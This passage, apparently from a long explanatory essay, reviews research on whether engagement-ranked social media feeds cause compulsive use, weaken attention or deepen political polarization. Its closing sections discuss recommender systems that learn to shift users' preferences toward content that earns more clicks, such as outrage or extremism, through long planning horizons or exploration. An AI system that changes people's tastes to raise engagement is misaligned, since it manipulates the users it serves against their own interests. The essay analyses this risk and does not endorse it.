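The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood think that most people who call themselves addicted to Instagram instead have a habit, meaning a behaviour that a familiar cue sets off automatically. They surveyed a roughly representative sample of 380 American Instagram users, according to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025). While 18% described themselves as addicted, only 2% (about eight people) had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction, as Net Influencer's *Most Instagram users overestimate their addiction to social media, study finds* reports.

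Anderson and Wood's argument rests on which symptoms occur together. Frequent use was closely linked to opening the app automatically. Withdrawal, conflict with the rest of life and repeated failure to cut down were closely linked to feeling addicted and mostly unrelated to habit, according to ScienceBlog. The researchers also think the addiction label is harmful. People who overestimate their addiction find self-control harder and feel guiltier, according to Science Media Centre España's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025).

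Anderson and Wood's 2% is not directly comparable with the figure in Digital Addiction, in which 41% of participants often or always experienced at least one sign of severe addiction. Allcott and colleagues counted anyone with a single sign and asked about the whole phone, while Anderson and Wood used a scale of six symptoms and asked about one app.

These results are a good reason to doubt that large numbers of adults have a clinical disorder, but they don't show that people use Instagram only as much as they want to. The nurse who stops scrolling at midnight instead of ten might report no withdrawal and no conflict, and still lose two hours a night. A self-report survey also can't show whether the ranking, the notifications or something else formed the habit.

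### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

If feeds keep people using them against their better judgement, we might expect people's lives to improve when they leave. The largest test of this took place before the 2020 American election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to close their accounts temporarily for $25 a week. A random 27% received $150 to stay away for six weeks. The rest received $25 to stay away for only the first week, so that both groups experienced closing an account.

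Everyone then reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the previous four weeks. Six weeks without Facebook improved a combined index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.041. These effects are small. The average psychological intervention in a meta-analysis the researchers cite improves emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations, so leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect and leaving Instagram about 15%. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes.

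According to phone records, people who left Instagram spent all of their freed time on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of theirs that way. The experiment therefore compared Instagram with whatever people used instead, which may well have included other feeds ranked by engagement. If every such feed were equally harmful, people who swapped one for another would feel no better, and the experiment would not detect the harm.

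The study also measured mood rather than compulsion. The nurse might be cheerful and still wish to have gone to bed at ten. Allcott and colleagues also note that participants had agreed to give up their accounts for money, and that the effects might differ outside an election or if many users left together. The results make it hard to argue that Facebook and Instagram made the average adult much unhappier in 2020 than other apps would have, but they don't settle whether the ranking made anyone use the apps compulsively.

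### Attention

Much of the evidence on distraction is correlational. In November 2025, a widely shared meta-analysis combined 71 studies of more than 98,000 people and linked heavier viewing of short videos to poorer attention and self-control. PetaPixel covered it under the headline *TikTok and Instagram Reels Cause Real Brain Rot, Major Study Finds* (2025), but a correlation cannot show that the videos cause the harm, because people who already struggle to concentrate may find short videos more appealing than long ones.

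*Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which an app blocked all mobile internet on participants' iPhones for two weeks. A comparison group had the same block later. The researchers measured sustained attention with a task in which images fade slowly into one another and people must respond to most of them but hold back for a rare one. This tests attention without relying on people's own view of how distracted they are.

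Average daily screen time fell from 314 minutes to 161 during the block. Performance on the attention task improved by about as much as it normally declines over ten years of ageing, or by a quarter of the gap between healthy adults and people with ADHD. Two weeks after the block ended, screen time had risen only to 265 minutes, so part of the reduction persisted, as Allcott and colleagues also found after their payments stopped.

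Symptoms of depression also improved, with an effect size of 0.56, which Castelo and colleagues describe as larger than the average effect of antidepressants. This comparison favours blocking phone internet access, because the 0.56 measures change from people's own symptoms before the trial, whereas drug trials usually subtract the improvement of patients who took a placebo. The trial could not include a placebo because people know whether their phone has internet access.

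Participants also knew that the study was about smartphone use, and those who kept the block on for at least ten days had better attention and mental health from the start, Pamela Ferdinand reports on the website Green Social Thought. Only 57% of participants installed the app, and only a quarter lasted the full two weeks, according to Texas McCombs' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*. The results therefore include many people who gave up or never started, and the trial is a poor guide to what would happen if everyone went offline.

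The trial is good evidence that constant internet access on a phone harms concentration, but weak evidence that recommenders do, because the block stopped email, web browsing and work messages as well as TikTok. Shah's objection about email therefore applies to the trial. It also applies to Digital Addiction, in which people paid to cut back reported better concentration and less distraction but no significant change in happiness, depression or anxiety.

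### Experiments that change the ranking

In a 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues propose classifying a design feature as addictive if people use it in the moment but would remove it if they could choose in advance, and as merely engaging if they would choose to keep it. Both kinds of feature increase the time people spend, so an experiment that finds only a rise in use doesn't show that ranking is addictive.

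In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) studied a TikTok-like video platform in India with about 200 million users. Its algorithm chose posts to maximise the time people spent on the platform. For two million randomly chosen users, the platform replaced the algorithm's choices with random posts, while six million others kept the usual feed. Over a month, time on the platform fell by 35% among users shown random posts, but the number of posts they viewed fell by only 14%, which suggests that they also spent less time on each one.

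Because people did not volunteer for the experiment and the rest of the app stayed the same, the result is strong evidence that personalised ranking increases use. It does not establish whether the extra use was unwanted, because a random feed removes both the posts that people can't resist and the posts that they would have been glad to see. Kalra concludes that people value personalisation. The users whose viewing fell most also reported spending more time on other platforms, so their total screen time probably fell by less.

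An experiment at Netflix changed the ranking less drastically. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) studied about 8.6 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. Some kept a frozen version of the recommender, while others received each improvement as engineers released it. Those with the improved recommender watched more, and more of their viewing came from recommendations. They also shifted from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones.

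The researchers, all Netflix employees at the time, interpret the results as a sign that the improved system found programmes people liked more. This is plausible and fits the move away from the biggest hits. However, they concede that better recommendations could also draw people into watching marginal titles when they would otherwise have done something else. They measured viewing but not regret, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the extra viewing was welcome.

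An experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, comes closer to testing for addiction. According to the trial's registration, *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)* (Gao, 2025), one group had to log out of their accounts for four weeks to stop the algorithm personalising what they saw, while another group gave up the app entirely. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* reports that the group without personalisation used Douyin less afterwards and said they worked or studied more efficiently. Those who had quit the app went back to using it much as before, and their mental health was worse.

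This pattern suggests that personalisation helps keep a habit going, and that a few weeks of a duller feed may weaken the habit more than abstinence does. But people who had seen the duller feed also came to think less of Douyin. They may have used it less because the feed reminded them of its faults, or because they now associated it with a worse product. Logging out may also have changed more than the ranking, since people usually need to be logged in to comment or see the accounts they follow.

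The researchers also tested directly for an effect of ranking on cognition, using tests that included the Stroop test, in which people must name the colour of a word's ink and ignore the word itself. Neither group's scores changed, even among people who stopped using the app, and only the participants' own reports of efficiency improved. These results don't contradict those of Castelo and colleagues, who measured a different kind of attention and blocked far more than one app.

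A ranking system can also undo an attempt to reduce use. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that ran a campaign of sleep reminders to discourage late-night viewing. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign. Luo attributes this to the campaign showing people content that the algorithm would not normally have tried on them. In this account, many watched it, and the algorithm learned to show them more.

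In the two-self model, reminders shorten sessions in a very moreish feed because the other items stay the same. In Luo's experiment, by contrast, the feed learned from people's responses to the reminder. The experiment is unusual in tracing a rise in late-night viewing to a change in what the algorithm had learned. Some of those viewers would presumably have preferred to sleep, but the experiment recorded only what they watched.

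### Overuse without a recommender

In *Just One More Clip* (2025), the Princeton economist Renjie Bao found a great deal of compulsive use among viewers of an American drama serial with episodes about a minute long. The story fixes the order of the episodes, so a recommender has nothing to rank once someone has started watching. This suggests that ranking is not the main cause of compulsive use.

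Viewers paid by topping up their accounts, and the price per episode depended on how much they bought at once. Bao used their purchases to infer how much they had planned to watch, since someone who expects to finish a series has reason to buy a large bundle at the start. Viewers watched 23 more episodes than they had intended, or 82% more, and spent $5.51 more than necessary. Bao inferred the plans using a model, so the 82% is less direct evidence than the reductions in Digital Addiction, but the viewers did pay extra because they planned badly.

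Bao blames the short length of the episodes. In a later version of the abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026) reprints, he estimates that each bout of temptation lasts about eleven minutes. Someone watching one-minute episodes therefore has to decide repeatedly whether to continue while still tempted, whereas someone watching an hour-long programme would decide after the temptation had passed. In Bao's simulations, longer episodes, default limits and breaks all help, and none of them requires a different ranking.

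Feeds such as TikTok combine very short items with aggressive personalisation, and outsiders have difficulty separating the effects of the two. *Short-form video platforms drive mobile overuse* compares Americans who took up TikTok with others who took up Instagram or Facebook before those apps had short videos. The TikTok group's total phone use rose by up to 17%. The researchers attribute this to the format, but TikTok also relied more than its rivals on an algorithm to choose videos from strangers. People also chose which app to join, so those who joined TikTok may have differed from the start.

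Ranking and the short-video format may also strengthen each other's effects. A viewer who loses interest in Bao's serial can only stop or keep watching, but a personalised feed can switch to a more tempting video. This is a reason to expect ranking to increase the overuse that short videos cause, though Bao's data cannot show by how much.

The similarity between Kalra's 35% and Digital Addiction's 31% is a coincidence. The 35% is the share of time on the Indian platform due to personalised ranking, and it includes viewing that people were glad of. The 31% is the estimated share of use in the American study due to self-control problems, and it includes overuse of messages, browsers and anything else on the six apps. The share of use that is both unwanted and due to ranking could be close to either figure or close to zero.

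An experiment could narrow this range by giving some people an engagement-ranked feed and others a different one, then offering everyone the time limits from *Digital Addiction*. If engagement ranking causes compulsive use, people with the engagement-ranked feed should set limits further below their actual use, or pay more to keep them. *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes a preregistered trial that uses part of this design. Some of the 700 TikTok users in the trial turned personalisation off for two weeks, and the researchers measured problematic use before and after. The trial was still under way when the paper was written.

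Experiments have shown that personalised ranking makes people spend more time on an app, and that many adults spend more time on their phones than they would choose in advance. Ranking probably causes some of that unwanted use, since people are unlikely to want all the time it adds, but how much it causes is unknown. The evidence that ranking damages attention is weaker, because the best of it comes from blocking all internet access on people's phones, which doesn't isolate the effect of ranking.

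## Whether engagement ranking divides people

Suppose a woman and her brother vote for different parties, and her feed starts to show her more angry posts about his party. She might scroll past them unmoved, in which case only her exposure has changed. The posts might change her opinion about immigration but leave her as fond of his party's voters as before. Or she might keep all her opinions but come to despise the people who disagree with her, and only this contempt is affective polarization. She might also come to believe that most people on her own side hate the other side, whether or not she does.

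Researchers have measured all of these, often in separate experiments. They have good evidence that engagement ranking can fill a feed with angrier political posts, but much less evidence that it makes people hate their political opponents.

### What the ranking adds to a feed

An angry feed may simply reflect whom a person follows. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, allowed for this by comparing two timelines for the same person. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and reported what emotions each author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted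 to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said how the tweet left them feeling about each political side.

The table shows how far the ranked timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
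| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to make people happier and less angry, because platforms choose their rankings partly by whether users come back. Readers were happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The ranking seems to have favoured tweets that provoked emotion. The pattern was similar when GPT-4, rather than the participants, judged the tweets.

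The last two rows are relevant to the claim that people's behaviour departs from what they want. Participants slightly preferred Twitter's selection overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order. Twitter had found in its own tests that the ranked timeline kept people on the site for longer. So for politics, what held people's attention differed from what they said they wanted. However, people answering a survey quickly may not have thought carefully about what they want.

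Milli and colleagues also ranked tweets by those answers, giving each tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. They kept the ten highest-scoring out of about twenty. The resulting timeline was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and tweets from political opponents became rarer.

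Suppose a Democrat's twenty tweets include four attacks on Republicans and four on Democrats. If she asks to keep the first four and remove the others, she sees half as many attacks, but still sees every attack on Republicans. Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what readers said they wanted, and found no significant difference between this timeline and Twitter's in how readers felt about either political side. This gives some support to the worry that a feed could give committed partisans what they want without reducing division.

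The test drew on a small pool of tweets, about half of them selected by engagement ranking, so people may have had few civil tweets from opponents to choose from. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell and the timeline did not become more one-sided, so a modest adjustment might avoid that side effect.

In later work on the same platform, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) labelled the values expressed by posts in the feeds of 715 American users. They too found a mismatch between the feed and users' self-described values, which they attribute to tensions within engagement itself.

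Outsiders cannot see every adjustment a company makes to its ranking, so an audit of Twitter cannot show that engagement alone was responsible. William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues avoided this problem by writing their own rankings for Bluesky, a network similar to Twitter that lets outsiders build feeds. They randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, according to the university's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). One feed favoured posts predicted to get engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of extreme users. The engagement feed contained more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one, by roughly 37% before the election and by as much as 80% after it.

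Facebook's ranking worked differently, at least in 2020. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved volunteers on Facebook and Instagram to chronological feeds. Compared with those feeds, the normal ranking showed people less political content and less content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook it showed them more uncivil language. Commercial rankings use many factors besides predicted engagement, and their effect on a feed depends on how those factors are combined.

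### Bubbles of like-minded content

According to the well-known filter bubble theory, feeds divide people by learning which side each person favours and showing them little else. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested this theory on Facebook during the 2020 election in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. Their study, like that of Guess and colleagues, was part of a collaboration in which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran experiments with academics but could not block publication of the results.

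They found that the median American user got about half of their content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 15% from sources with opposing politics. Only a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

Facebook ranked posts from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen group among 23,377 volunteers. For three months, these posts made up 36% of what the group saw, compared with 54% for the other volunteers. The group also saw less uncivil language. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, which included affective polarization and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

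This may be because the experiment changed people's political reading very little. Political posts made up only about 7% of the median user's feed, and a little over half of those came from like-minded sources. That is roughly four posts in every hundred, so cutting them by a third removes one or two. Most of the replacements came from sources on neither side. People were also more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.

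In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues showed people far more concentrated political content. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people, using real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three, participants watched a starting video and then chose up to four more, each from a menu of four recommendations. Some participants got menus in which three of the four videos took the same side as the one they had just watched, while others got menus split evenly between the two sides.

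The slanted menus led conservatives to choose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often and liberals to choose them 6 points more often. But most effects on policy opinions were indistinguishable from zero, and the largest significant one was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues found no consistent effect on affective polarization either.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level, and their opinions ended up much the same whichever sequence they watched. However, moderates who watched conservative videos became slightly more conservative than moderates who watched liberal ones, so the method could detect persuasion when it occurred.

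These results count against the claim that slanted recommendations quickly radicalise large numbers of people. They are weaker evidence about the effects of months of viewing. Participants in the first three experiments watched for 23 minutes on average, and the two menus differed by only one video in four. The recommendations also were not based on a person's past viewing. Both Liu's team and Nyhan's altered the political slant of what people saw, so neither tested engagement ranking as a whole.

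### Switching the algorithm off and on

Guess and colleagues came closer to testing the whole ranking by replacing it with chronological order. People spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with Guess, reports that cutting the number of reshared posts did not change attitudes either. According to its introduction, "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization".

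That conclusion assumes that switching a ranking off undoes the effects of switching it on. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this assumption without X's involvement. X let its users choose between a ranked "For You" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. In summer 2023 the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the study, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching in either direction.

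The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers for the political attitudes mean a move in a conservative or pro-Kremlin direction.

| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| View that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
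| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the ranked feed on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except the one in the last row, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a bell curve to about the 55th percentile. In percentage terms, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

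Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed showed more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many from news organisations. Among people who switched to the ranked feed, 12% followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Posts from followed accounts continue to appear in the chronological feed after the user switches the ranking off.

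The researchers estimated the size of this effect by comparing the two groups' chronological feeds. Conservative accounts supplied about 15% of the posts for people who had never left the chronological feed and about 24% for people who had spent seven weeks with the ranked feed. A researcher who started observing the second group only when they switched the ranking off would see the 24% and conclude that the ranking had little effect.

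Most of Meta's volunteers had probably used ranked feeds for a long time before the experiments began, and when the ranking stopped, they still followed any accounts it had led them to follow. The experiments therefore measured what ranking added to a network that it might already have shaped. This limits what we can conclude from the null results of 2020, but it doesn't make them evidence of harm. Nobody has reported a matching experiment that switches the ranking on for Facebook users. Many people use Facebook to keep up with family and friends they already know, so its ranking may have less influence over whom they follow.

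The explanation also fits experiments in which people left a platform, which removes the posts of followed accounts as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues note that quitting Facebook reduced political polarization in a 2018 trial. In the 2020 trial of closing accounts, by contrast, researchers found only a reduction in support for Trump that fell short of their preregistered threshold for significance.

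However, participants had chosen their starting feeds, and those on the chronological feed had rejected the default. They were older and better educated than the others, and more of them used X for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who dislike being steered might both avoid the ranked feed and react differently to it. Many of the chronological users had presumably used the ranked feed before, so the experiment may not have measured their first exposure to it.

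The rightward shift also needs explaining, since predicting likes and replies is not inherently conservative. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argued that the ranking had amplified what was already attracting attention, which was conservative content at that time and place. On his account, the same system might push opinion leftwards elsewhere. Gauthier and colleagues add that the effect may depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it compared X's feeds as the company had built them.

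Whether such a shift divides people depends on whose views change. If everyone becomes slightly more conservative, the distance between the parties stays the same. In this experiment, the shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. That would put the parties further apart on policy, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. Feelings towards the two parties didn't show a similar change. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty and dislike of opponents are too rigid to change much in seven weeks, whereas people are still forming their views on current events.

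### Moving hostile posts up and down

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) showed that those feelings can shift within ten days if an experiment targets hostile posts directly. The researchers used a browser extension that reordered the feed on X as it loaded. The 2024 version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, describes the procedure in detail.

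A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Hostile posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw. In one experiment, the extension moved these posts so far down the feed that exposure fell by 91%. In a parallel experiment, it inserted hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, and exposure rose by 23%. The changes lasted a week during the 2024 presidential campaign, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed one of the two experiments.

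Participants rated their warmth toward the opposing party on a feeling thermometer from 0 to 100. Relative to a control group, seeing fewer hostile posts raised their ratings by 2.11 degrees (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more lowered them by 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79). Participants also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling when they saw fewer hostile posts, and more when they saw more, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

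The ranges nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller than two degrees. But the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts were responsible. Most participants also noticed no change in their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the shifts with about three years of change in the United States. The comparison is accurate but easy to misread, because the national average moves slowly and two degrees is a small part of a hundred-degree scale. The effect cannot keep building at two degrees a week, which would carry someone from one end of the scale to the other within a year. It presumably levels off, and may disappear when the feed returns to normal. Nobody yet knows whether it lasts, according to Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment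 shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, a summary from the publisher of *Science*.

The experiment shows how hostile posts affect readers, but the case against engagement ranking also requires evidence that the ranking promotes such posts, and the evidence from X is mixed. Piccardi and colleagues found that participants engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. If that is generally true, engagement ranking promotes hostile posts mainly because it promotes political ones. But Milli and colleagues found that even among political tweets, Twitter's ranking chose angrier ones. The two studies covered different years, and Piccardi's team measured how participants behaved, while Milli's measured which tweets Twitter's software selected.

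### What people think everyone else feels

A feed can also mislead people about each other. Someone who sees a hundred furious posts may conclude that the whole country is furious, even if a few people wrote most of them. According to a summary of the published paper *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, only 13.6% of Brady's participants on Bluesky ever engaged with a toxic post, and the most active 5% accounted for three quarters of such engagement.

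After the election, people with the engagement feed came to think their network disliked the other party about 4.5 points more. They also became worse at judging how acceptable other people found toxic political posts. Accounts of the study differ on the direction of this error. In the Northwestern University release, Brady says people underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts, but according to the summary, they underestimated how tolerant others were. In both accounts, the direction surprised the researchers. This fits the summary better, since one would expect a feed full of outrage to make outrage look normal.

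These mistaken beliefs did not noticeably change how people behaved. The engagement feed had no significant effect on what participants posted, liked or shared, and their positions on political issues became no more extreme. Measured hostility between the parties rose slightly, but not significantly. Brady and colleagues could rule out large effects on behaviour, but not small ones.

On Bluesky, the feed designed to limit extreme users contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and people who used it judged others' standards more accurately. It did not significantly reduce the animosity people perceived. After the election, participants also enjoyed Bluesky more with this feed than with the engagement feed. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not apply to more politically balanced networks.

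*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* supports the idea that ranking distorts what people learn about each other, with four preregistered studies of 7,295 people in a simulated social network. A simulation gives researchers more control than a real network does, but participants have less reason to care about the strangers whose posts they read.

False beliefs about other people's hostility could matter even if nobody's own feelings change at first. If the woman in the opening example comes to think that her brother's friends hate people like her, she may stop going to his parties and lose her best source of evidence that they don't. Brady's experiment could only have detected such a change if it happened within eight weeks.

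### Why feelings moved in one experiment and not in others

Gauthier and Piccardi both studied X, a year apart, but only Piccardi's team changed how people felt about the other party. Their different changes to the feed probably explain much of this. Piccardi's team removed nine in ten hostile posts and left most of the remaining feed alone, while Gauthier's team changed the whole feed at once. The ranked feed contained more activists, but also more entertainment, which made up 52% of its posts compared with 42% of the chronological feed. The extra entertainment may have diluted any effect the activists had on people's feelings. The chronological feed also contained hostility, because people choose to follow angry accounts.

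The Facebook experiments involved similar trade-offs. Showing posts in chronological order reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content, and these changes could have had opposite effects on users' feelings.

The effects are also small enough to be compatible with some null results. If people's ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of about 20 degrees, Piccardi's 2.11-degree effect is roughly 0.1 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so they could have missed an effect the size of Piccardi's.

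On Bluesky, engagement ranking increased toxic content by 13% to 17%. That is somewhat less than the 23% increase in hostile posts that cooled feelings towards opponents by about two and a half degrees on X. The two teams defined their categories differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that engagement ranking would cool feelings by a couple of degrees at most over a few weeks. An effect that small would make the slight, non-significant rise in hostility on Bluesky less surprising.

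### What short experiments on individuals miss

The longest of these experiments lasted three months, but some people have used ranked feeds for more than a decade. A small effect might fade as people get used to it, or persist because of the accounts they follow. A ranking might also change what people want to see.

The average effect can be small even if a few people change a great deal. If one user in a hundred moved by two standard deviations and nobody else moved, the average would shift by 0.02 standard deviations, far too little for any of these experiments to detect. One in a hundred of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the United States in 2020 would be more than two million people. Liu and colleagues looked for especially susceptible groups and found none, but they say their samples could have missed a small one.

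Findings also go out of date because companies change their rankings without notice. Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, point out that most experiments on live platforms need the company's cooperation, which researchers rarely get. Browser extensions and Bluesky's open design reduce this dependence, but they cannot reach most people who scroll on their phones.

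The largest gap in the evidence is how engagement ranking affects the people who write posts. A senator's staff might learn that insults spread further than policy and start writing more of them. Everyone who follows the senator would then see the insults, including people with chronological feeds. An experiment that compares people with ranked and chronological feeds would miss this effect because it reaches both groups.

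To put this more exactly, let H(own feed, other people's feeds) stand for how hostile a typical person feels. An experiment on individuals measures:

H(ranked, ranked) − H(chronological, ranked)

Critics of engagement ranking are usually asking about:

H(ranked, ranked) − H(chronological, chronological)

The experiment leaves out the difference between these:

H(chronological, ranked) − H(chronological, chronological)

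Ranking can also affect someone with a chronological feed, because they live among people whose feeds are ranked. They still see what politicians and journalists write to attract attention, and hear what friends repeat over dinner. Milli and colleagues suggest that their audit may understate the long-term effect of ranking, because posts by people who have learned to write for the algorithm also appear in the chronological timeline.

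Engagement ranking may also change what people post, which the experiments did not measure. This effect could be larger than everything they did measure, or close to zero if politicians would have written the same insults anyway. To measure it, researchers would have to switch whole communities to a different ranking and give people time to adapt what they post.

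## How systems can change the preferences they learn from

In the two-self model, a company can misread a user's tastes but cannot alter them. A company running a real feed may do both. Suppose a music service with a huge pop catalogue and very little jazz wants more plays from a jazz fan. It can find the jazz, or it can play pop until the listener comes to like pop. Both increase plays, but the second replaces the listener's preference with one that is easier to satisfy. This is an induced preference shift, a change in what a user wants caused by the system's own choices.

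A change in preferences isn't always bad, since people often come to love music because a friend kept playing it. It can also be hard to recognise, because someone who hears Portuguese fado once and then plays it every evening may have acquired a taste or discovered one they already had. Critics of recommender systems object more narrowly that training for clicks favours changing people whenever the change brings more clicks, whether or not they would welcome it.

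### Russell's conjecture

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, is the best-known proponent of this view. On a World Economic Forum podcast, he said that the way to maximise clicks is to send people "a chain of content that turns them into somebody else", someone who will click more readily on whatever comes next. The software has only a record of what each user saw and clicked, with no concept of a person, and training finds the sequence of posts that gets the most clicks in the long run. Russell thinks that predictable users earn a company more, and that people with extreme political views are more predictable. If so, the software could push people towards extremism without anyone intending it.

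People's preferences can be changed. In slides for an AI safety workshop, Franklin (2022) cites an experiment in which researchers secretly altered participants' recorded answers, and many participants then changed their views to match. For the conjecture to hold, changing people must also produce more clicks than showing them what they already like, and training must detect that gain among the other reasons that clicks rise and fall. Predictability alone is not enough, because a user who ignores everything is perfectly predictable but earns the company nothing.

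Russell called the available evidence suggestive but not conclusive, and noted that platforms keep the relevant data to themselves. He based his claim about what the algorithms have learned on mathematical models.

### Why the planning horizon matters

Suppose a system can show a user either varied posts or outrage. Varied posts get an average of 0.6 clicks per step. Outrage gets 0.5 at first, but seeing it once makes the user like it more, and it gets 0.8 from then on.

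| Steps counted | Clicks from variety | Clicks from outrage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

A system picks variety when it maximises clicks one step ahead, but outrage when it maximises them over five steps, or even two. It counts the user's initial dislike of outrage only as a small early loss of clicks, which later clicks make up for.

A recommender with a short horizon has no incentive to plan such a change, but it can still cause one by accident. Recommenders try out unfamiliar posts to learn what works. If this one shows outrage at random in one step out of ten, 88% of users will see some within twenty steps. For those users, outrage then becomes the better choice even when the recommender looks only one step ahead. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) mathematically analyses a similar problem, in which a system treats tastes as fixed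 while its recommendations change them.

Short horizons cause other problems. Clickbait earns a click today but erodes the user's trust, and a one-step system ignores that loss. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) reports that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A short horizon can also prevent changes that people would enjoy. In a simulation that PsyPost describes, a system that correctly accounted for changing tastes still showed too little variety, because it stopped measuring before users could benefit from learning to appreciate new genres.

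Some companies now train recommenders for the longer term. According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), Spotify's researchers built one on the hypothesis that recommendations help listeners form lasting habits with particular podcasts, albums or playlists. It predicts both whether a person will try something and how strong the resulting habit will be. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system that learns from early signs of long-term use, such as "rabbit hole" browsing from one Pin to the next. Although a weekly podcast may be exactly what a listener wants, rewarding recommendations for their effect on later behaviour would also reward a system for changing people's tastes when the change is profitable.

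### Hidden incentives

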